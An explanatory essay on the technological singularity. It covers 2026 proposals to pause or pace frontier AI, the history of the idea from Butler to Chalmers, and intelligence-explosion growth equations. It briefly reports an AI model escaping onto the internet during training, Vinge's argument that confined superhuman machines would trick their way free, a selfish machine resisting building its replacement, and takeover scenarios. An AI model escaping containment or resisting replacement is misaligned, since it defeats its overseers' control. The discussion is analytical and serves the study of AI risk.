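# The technological singularity and the dispute over where AI development should stop

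## What would it mean to stop AI development at a certain point?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which humans could no longer foresee or follow technological change, usually because machines smarter than people would be driving it. In 2026 the idea became part of a practical dispute over whether AI companies should stop making AI more capable and, if so, at what point. In September, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, backed a call to slow down and said that people will come to see the present as the dawn of the singularity, according to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026).

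Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly agreed, though Musk named no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. In an OpenAI statement on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how far AI may outstrip people. None of these leaders has specified a value at which progress should stop. Infobae's opinion column *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) complained that OpenAI's statement sets no number, deadline or arbiter, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* found no concrete values in Amodei's follow-up essay either.

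Today's models can write and test software, find weaknesses in computer systems and settle open problems in mathematics, often with little human help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR's tests could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models do worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

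### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Making one begins with pretraining, in which engineers collect a very large body of text and code, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict text. Its average prediction error is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

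In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high grades more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is why it has driven gains in coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose new research directions this way is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

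Where to draw a line on AI development depends partly on how much pretraining and later training each contribute to a model's abilities, which researchers describe differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates the intelligence, along with abilities that nobody can predict well in advance, and that later training mostly draws them out. If he is right, a limit on pretraining would restrict the creation of those abilities. But the contribution of each stage has changed over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were assuming that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's figures support this for that period. The blogger thezvi,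 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, barely differ in pretraining, so nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. A line based on pretraining alone would have captured almost none of that progress. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving again.

After training, the model can work as an agent. Software connects it to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Some of these tasks are now AI research. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the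 gain to help from AI. When AI systems do the research that produces their successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part.

Every proposed line applies to some part of this sequence. A limit on prediction error applies to pretraining, while a limit on computing power applies to training as a whole. Tests for dangerous abilities are most informative after reinforcement learning, when the model can do what its developers trained it to do. Limits on speed often apply to the agent stage, especially to a model's work on the next model.

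### Human level, superintelligence and training compute

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do about everything a capable person can do intellectually. DeepMind and OpenAI define it differently. DeepMind's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not DeepMind's. For example, it might outperform people at most paid work but lack some mental ability that few jobs need.

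Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a DeepMind report of June 2026 compares it with what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four possible routes to it: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. A rule that blocked only one of these routes would leave the others open.

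Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine that performed a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 of them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Training compute doesn't directly measure ability, which is what the terms "human level" and "superintelligence" describe. Two models with equal compute can differ a good deal in ability if one company has better methods.

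### The five parts of a stopping rule

Consider an old dam. An engineer has painted a mark on the reservoir wall, and if the water rises above it the operator must open the sluices and draw the level down. The operator may not refill the reservoir until an engineer has inspected the dam and signed it off. Nobody finds this rule hard to understand, and it contains everything that a rule for stopping AI development would need:

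1. The quantity measured. For the dam it is the height of the water. For AI it might be training compute, pretraining loss or a score on a test of some dangerous ability.
2. The value that triggers the rule, which for the dam is the painted mark.
3. The action required. The dam's operator opens the sluices. An AI company might have to halt training, hold back a model's release, or bar the model from AI research.
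4. The condition for resuming. The dam has to pass an inspection; an AI company might have to show that it can monitor its models reliably.
5. The body that decides. Someone has to read the gauge, declare that the water has passed the mark and sign the certificate. For AI this could be the company itself, an outside auditor, a government agency or an organisation under a treaty.

The second part, deciding where the mark belongs, is harder for AI than for a dam. An engineer can calculate a dam's mark because water pressure rises with depth in a known way. No comparable calculation connects a given amount of compute or pretraining loss with a given danger. Pachocki, who favours using loss, concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Measurement can also be difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities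 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

A dam operator can bring the water back below the mark, and the dam is then as safe as before. A company can delete a model or lock it away, but its staff still know how they made it. A mark for AI therefore has to be set below the level people fear, by a margin that depends on how fast models improve between measurements.

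What developers stop doing matters as much as the point at which they stop. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack computer networks, withholding its release would help, but barring it from AI research would not. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, barring the model from that research would help, but withholding its release would not, because the company could still use it to develop the next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on compute or automated research from release delays, which leave capabilities growing as fast as before. A halt to training prevents the next model from being built but doesn't affect the models customers already have.

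A company can stop development even when most of the rule is missing, as OpenAI did recently. On 20 September 2026, one of its models got onto the internet during training through a fault in the network filters. Infobae reports that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. The action was clear, but an incident prompted it rather than a measurement, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart. OpenAI says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards.

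### Pause, ceiling and pacing

A pause halts the training of more capable models, either for a time or until a condition is met. A permanent ceiling is a level that AI may never pass, which is a stopping rule without the fourth part. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. In its original data, that length doubled about every four months. The figures below illustrate what would happen if a model could complete 16-hour tasks today and the trend continued. They are not a forecast.

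| Policy | Task length after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Four-month pause, then the old speed | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Pacing at half speed | about 45 hours | 128 hours |
| Ceiling at 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |

The pause delays every later date by four months and changes nothing else. Pacing adds more delay the longer it lasts. At half speed, models take two years to make one year's progress. The ceiling has no effect for most of the first year, then becomes the strictest rule. The table gives a generous estimate of the pause's effect because it assumes that nothing improves in the meantime. If researchers kept finding better methods while training was stopped, the company would recover part of the lost time as soon as it resumed.

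People in the dispute do not always distinguish a pause from a slowdown. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes the same proposal as a possible mandated pause and, two paragraphs later, as a slowdown. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says he wants his proposed limits to rise as confidence in safety grows. That makes them closer to a series of conditional pauses than to a permanent ceiling. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable and asks for pacing instead.

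Pacing has more than one meaning. For Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. Applying this definition raises the earlier problem of choosing a value for the capability level. The line between pacing and a pause is also thin, because a pacing law that blocks a training run until safety measures catch up requires the company to pause.

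All three policies assume that there is still time to act. The singularity matters here because it is the basis for the claim that, after a certain point, it would be too late to stop. According to Euro2day's *Άλτμαν*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we" had already passed the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Seventeen months later he was asking for limits, which would be pointless if it were really too late to turn back.

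## Where does the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The fear that it might already be too late to stop is much older than Altman's remark about the event horizon. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that compared machines to living species. Butler wrote that people had bred machines from the lever, the wedge and the pulley, and he expected machines to eventually rule people. He thought they would probably treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them. He called for the destruction of every machine and added that if this had become impossible, the harm was already done.

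Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon*, Butler imagined a country that had acted on his advice. Its people had destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and banned further invention. They settled on 271 years after a long quarrel over a type of mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which was just recent enough to be destroyed. The number came from haggling and had no connection with danger. Butler was joking, but his Erewhonians specified both a measure (the age of a design) and a limit, which neither Altman nor Amodei has done.

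The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, predicted that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing's machines improve by learning from each other, whereas Butler's rely on people to improve them. Turing gave no date or detailed mechanism, and his threshold was the start of machine thinking.

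### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to create game theory and the modern computer and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

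That one sentence is weak evidence for a theory because the words are Ulam's, not von Neumann's, and later writers have made it more definite. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012) adds a version in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", though he calls it alleged. There are no thinking machines or dates in Ulam's sentence. The cause is technology in general, and the threshold is the end of human affairs as people know them, which a nuclear war could bring about as well as a computer. Ulam also recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

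### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism that Ulam's report lacked. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Danaylov quotes an earlier hint of the idea from 1847, when an editor named R. Thornton wondered whether mechanical calculators might one day find a way to remedy their own defects.

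In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would be mostly a matter of money, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

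The widely quoted version of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

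Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The self-improvement loop needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so a system could start it while remaining below human level at other things, such as poetry or diplomacy. Good also took for granted that each improvement would quickly make the next one possible, and a runaway depends on that assumption.

Good had little interest in stopping at human-level intelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains by the usual method. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the film-maker James Barrat, reproduces a passage in which Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent.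 On that estimate, machines would remain at human level only briefly before surpassing it.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, broke Good's single leap into stages in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected a general theory of problem solving first, then a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, and then one with roughly human ability in a few fields such as mathematics. After that, many copies would together match the world's computer scientists, and finally machines would exceed that community many times over.

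He considered self-improvement a critical step and knew that attempts at it had gone badly so far. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several areas but had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

Solomonoff then estimated the cost of the later stages. He guessed that in 1985 the hardware to match one human brain cost ten million dollars and that the cost was halving about every four years. The cost of ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the computer scientists, would fall from 100 billion dollars to about 100 million by 2025. From then on, the machines themselves would shorten the halving time. If spending was ten million dollars a year, the research community in his equations would become infinitely large about 11 years later, in 2036.

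He didn't believe in the infinity because, he pointed out, an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He instead assumed a growth factor of at least 100 and tried to picture the result. The previous century had produced relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and lasers, any of which might take a person years to understand. A scientific community 100 times larger could produce as much in a single year. On this account, the threshold that mattered to people was how fast they could absorb discoveries.

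### Vinge makes superhuman intelligence the essence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its modern meaning. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first published use of the idea. In its central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This concerned him professionally because writers of realistic science fiction could no longer set a story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

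Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, set out the cause in more detail. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first involves a machine clearly separate from people, and Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building a pure AI.

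He explained the expected speed with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. They would also create more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale, as in the loop Good described.

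Vinge said explicitly that he had changed von Neumann's idea. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would merely accumulate more technical riches than it could absorb. In a 2001 interview, he said that the future is unknowable in both versions, but that in his the specific reason is that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

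Vinge's threshold for the singularity varied. In 1993 it was intelligence greater than human. In the 2001 interview he said that things would be very different very soon after a machine reached human equivalence. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. A copy of an ordinary engineer's mind running a million times faster would be superhuman only in the weak sense.

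### What the metaphor does and does not imply

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x approaches zero from above, and it is undefined at zero. Ulam's tribute used the term "essential singularity", which refers to a more erratic kind. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at z = 0. Inside any circle around that point, however small, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, so someone who knew only that z was very close to zero could say almost nothing about the result. Ulam and von Neumann both knew the technical meaning, but nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that they meant more than a break in history.

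People confuse two features of a black hole. At the centre, Einstein's equations produce infinite density, which most physicists take as evidence that the theory fails there. Vinge's 1983 comparison was with this centre, where known laws stop working. Altman's remark referred instead to the event horizon, which lies further out, and so included the idea that nobody can turn back.

Those are different claims. A company might be able to switch off a model whose behavior it can't predict, and people might foresee an outcome but be unable to avoid it. The comparison with a black hole gives no reason to believe either claim about AI, so each needs its own argument.

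The metaphor doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite, either. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but finite on every date, and no point on its curve is special. The unpredictability may also be partial: a weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. An astronaut who fell through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at the crossing. If the singularity resembled a horizon in that respect, a rule for stopping at it would be useless, because nobody could tell from inside when they had reached it.

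### Moravec and Kurzweil put dates on the curve

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his predictions on the growth of computing power. According to Danaylov's summary of *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that robots would evolve into a series of artificial species from about 2030 or 2040 and eventually succeed humans. In a 1993 paper, he compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computer power within the decade to make reptile-like machines possible, and further growth over half a century to produce robots that learned like mammals and finally reasoned like people.

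Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the singularity famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the definition Danaylov quotes, it is a "future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to exponential growth in many technologies together. An entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, lists examples including Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. It gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045.

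Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A billion is a round number that doesn't correspond to any special point on his projected growth curve. If machine intelligence doubled every year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity about ten years earlier, with the same forecast of how the technology would grow.

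### Three schools, three thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the dangers of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools. The accelerating change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when future developments will happen. The event horizon school holds that minds smarter than humans will make the future impossible to foresee. The intelligence explosion school holds that minds able to improve intelligence will produce smarter minds, which will improve intelligence further, and so on. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, matches the schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, in that order.

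Yudkowsky argued that the schools' basic claims support one another but their strong versions conflict. If the future becomes unforeseeable once machines pass human intelligence, Kurzweil cannot extend his curves through that point to 2045. If Good is right, the curve should bend sharply upwards there rather than stay smooth. The schools also overlap more than the list suggests. Danaylov places Vinge equally in two of them, which seems right, since Vinge adopted Good's loop and then argued that nobody could predict what would follow it.

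If a laboratory had an AI that designed better AI than any human team but was poor at law, politics and persuasion, it would already have crossed the threshold by Good's reasoning. Vinge might say that the singularity had not quite arrived, because people would still understand most of what was going on and supply most of the world's ideas. On Kurzweil's curve, the day the AI was switched on would not stand out from other days.

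If discoveries in medicine, energy and weapons came too fast for institutions to cope, but no machine ever became smarter than a clever person, Ulam's sentence would still describe the situation well. Good's and Vinge's would not, because they concern intelligence greater than a human's.

Someone who wanted to stop before the singularity would therefore have to choose a school first. They would measure AI's skill at AI research under Good's version, its intelligence in all areas compared with that of humans under Vinge's, and the speed of progress under accelerating change, where a limit could sit anywhere on the curve.

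### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's few sentences into a formal argument. He used three levels. AI means a machine at least as intelligent as a human. AI+ means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

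1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he committed himself to much less than Vinge or Kurzweil had. He used "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, a lack of desire to create such systems, and active prevention.

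He offered two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers working deliberately should be able to do the same. For the second premise, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for instance with faster hardware or better learning. The argument could fail if the method can't be extended. Having children, for example, reliably produces human intelligence, but no one can extend it to produce much more. Similarly, if the only route to AI were an exact copy of a brain, the builders might have a human-level machine and no idea how to improve it.

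The loop depends on the third premise, in which Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and can design a successor that is 10 per cent better still. After 25 generations, intelligence has risen more than tenfold. If the gains instead halved with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent and superintelligence would never come. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much each gain in intelligence improves the ability to design the next system, which can't be determined by logic alone.

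The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected partly on the basis of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Muehlhauser (2012) answered that an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. On that definition, a ceiling on machine intelligence would matter only if it were close to the human level.

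### What the founders said about stopping

Good's famous sentence about the first ultraintelligent machine is usually quoted without its final condition, as it is in Danaylov's list. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention we need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would hardly need its instructions if it were docile, and they couldn't trust them if it weren't. Good offered no test of docility that anyone could apply before switching the machine on.

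Still, I. J. Good didn't want AI development to stop. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1959 he had acknowledged that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he proposed eventually having a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He suggested, half seriously, that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines could hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

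Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998, for an award from a computing society, he wrote a short autobiography that nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He now believed that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

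Solomonoff worried more about the use of inventions than about their discovery. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow. If the machines could not, he wrote, people would be foolish to use the technology. This is a modest stopping rule based on human understanding, though he did not say who would enforce it.

Vinge made the best-known argument that stopping is impossible. He held that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a country that forbids such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first.

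Vinge also rejected two other proposed safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free. The second proposal was to build rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model.

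The argument from competition works best for the early steps, since a better chess program or a better weapons designer does give its owner an advantage. But Vinge also insisted that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that builds one first gains nothing by it, and a government that believed him would have no reason to race for the last step. Governments would still race if they hoped to keep control, or could not tell which step was the last. That is plausible, but it makes Vinge's conclusion depend on what governments believe, which can change, so he went too far in treating the failure of a ban as a certainty.

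In notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which machines gain superhuman control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or more than a century and would allow planning and careful experiment. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, with humans surrendering all judgement in the last few hours.

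### How the forecasts have fared

| Writer | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Explosion in about 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2001 | Wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines far beyond the computer science community by about 2036 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots begin to form new artificial species from about 2030 or 2040 | Open |
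| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| Vinge, 1993 | Event not before 2005 or after 2030 | First half right, second half open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Vinge's 30-year period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model wrote fluently on almost any subject but still made elementary mistakes in reasoning. The claim that the technological means he predicted already existed in some form is too vague to test, although later models did grow out of the same methods. His other prediction, that the human era would end shortly afterwards, has not come true yet.

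The wider range, 2005 to 2030, has held up much better. Vinge reaffirmed it in 2003, although progress in AI then gave little support for it. Today's models surpass nearly all people at mathematics but still do worse at work that calls for judgement. Vinge's standard was superhuman intelligence in general, which AI has not reached, though the forecast has four years left to run.

He had also written that the singularity would not happen if machines could not automate the design of better hardware. Performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". In 2003 he added that the strongest argument against a singularity was that programmers might never organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so each tenfold improvement in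 the machine adds the same amount to what the program can do.

Software complexity turned out to be less of a barrier than Vinge feared, because engineers trained neural networks on text instead of trying to write intelligence by hand. He had advised readers to watch two trends, large software projects and the use of biological ideas in massively parallel systems, and the breakthrough came from the second. Good, who like Vinge guessed the method better than the date, had written in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

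Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. Chatbots can already pass short versions, but the bet Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is stricter and requires two-hour interviews. His 2045 forecast of intelligence a billion times that of humanity will be harder to check because there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence on that scale.

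## How could AI that builds AI make progress run away, and has this begun?

Chalmers's third premise, that machines smarter than any human would soon produce superintelligence, depends on how much each gain in ability helps with the next one. Economists similarly ask whether each technological discovery makes the next one easier or harder to reach. One of their equations applies to AI research with little change and shows what would have to be true for progress to run away.

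### From hired researchers to a feedback loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the growth rate of A depends on the number of researchers and on how hard new ideas are to find. More researchers raise the growth rate, but doubling their number usually less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The model therefore counts L researchers as L^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, because researchers find the easy ones first, so the model divides the growth rate by A^β, where β is greater than zero.

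As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend on A, and progress slows down unless laboratories keep hiring. That changes once AI can do the research itself. The number of researchers is then the number of AI systems that the chips can run, which rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and treating the number of chips as fixed, leaves a simple equation:

growth rate of A = g × A^k, where k = λ − β

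Here g is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1. The exponent k depends on how the extra research that better AI can do compares with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If k is positive, the extra research outweighs the difficulty, and every improvement speeds up the next. If k is zero, the two cancel out and growth is exponential. If k is negative, growth continues but keeps slowing down.

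Suppose that at its initial speed the software would double in a year, which makes g equal to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

| Time since the start | A if k = 0.2 | A if k = 0 | A if k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 4 years | 57 | 16 | 9.1 |
| 6 years | about 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 7 years | about 44 million | 128 | 30 |
| about 7.2 years | diverges | 147 | 32 |

With k at 0.2, the first doubling takes about 11 months, and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. That time is 1/(k × g), or about 7.2 years. Halving k to 0.1 would double it to 14.4 years. Solomonoff used equations of this general kind to get his infinity in 2036.

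The three columns differ little after two years, so ordinary measurement error would make it hard to tell early on whether progress was running away or already fading.

### Why nothing real becomes infinite

Like Solomonoff, the people who work on these models today generally expect the equation to stop fitting before A reaches infinity, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One reason is that a program has to perform at least some operations to do its job, which limits how efficient it can become.

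Another is that each trip round the loop takes time. In the example with k at 0.2, A passes 1,000 after about 5.4 years, and the next doubling takes less than three months. If developers need three months to build and train a new model, the software can only keep to the curve if each model brings a bigger jump than the last or the work gets quicker. The paper shows that bigger jumps alone are never enough for A to diverge. The generation time, which is the length of one trip, has to shrink towards zero. A compulsory waiting period between models would therefore rule out a true singularity, but not very fast growth.

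Growth can also fall between exponential and divergent. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, rather than with a power of it, A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. According to the paper, this narrow case is more likely when a model includes the generation time.

A ceiling on A may not be much comfort, because growth could still be explosive over most of the range that matters to people. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, software growing with k at 0.2 would reach it in under seven years, whereas steady doubling would take about 20.

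The equation also leaves out improvements in the AI researchers' intelligence, which could make progress faster. Because A measures efficiency, a thousandfold rise means a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each no smarter than before. A laboratory could put some of that research into making them smarter instead, and presumably would if that sped up progress more. The paper therefore treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound.

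### Does software improve faster than the effort behind it?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, used historical data to examine whether k is positive. It considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same, and called runaway progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion. The condition for one is that software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing.

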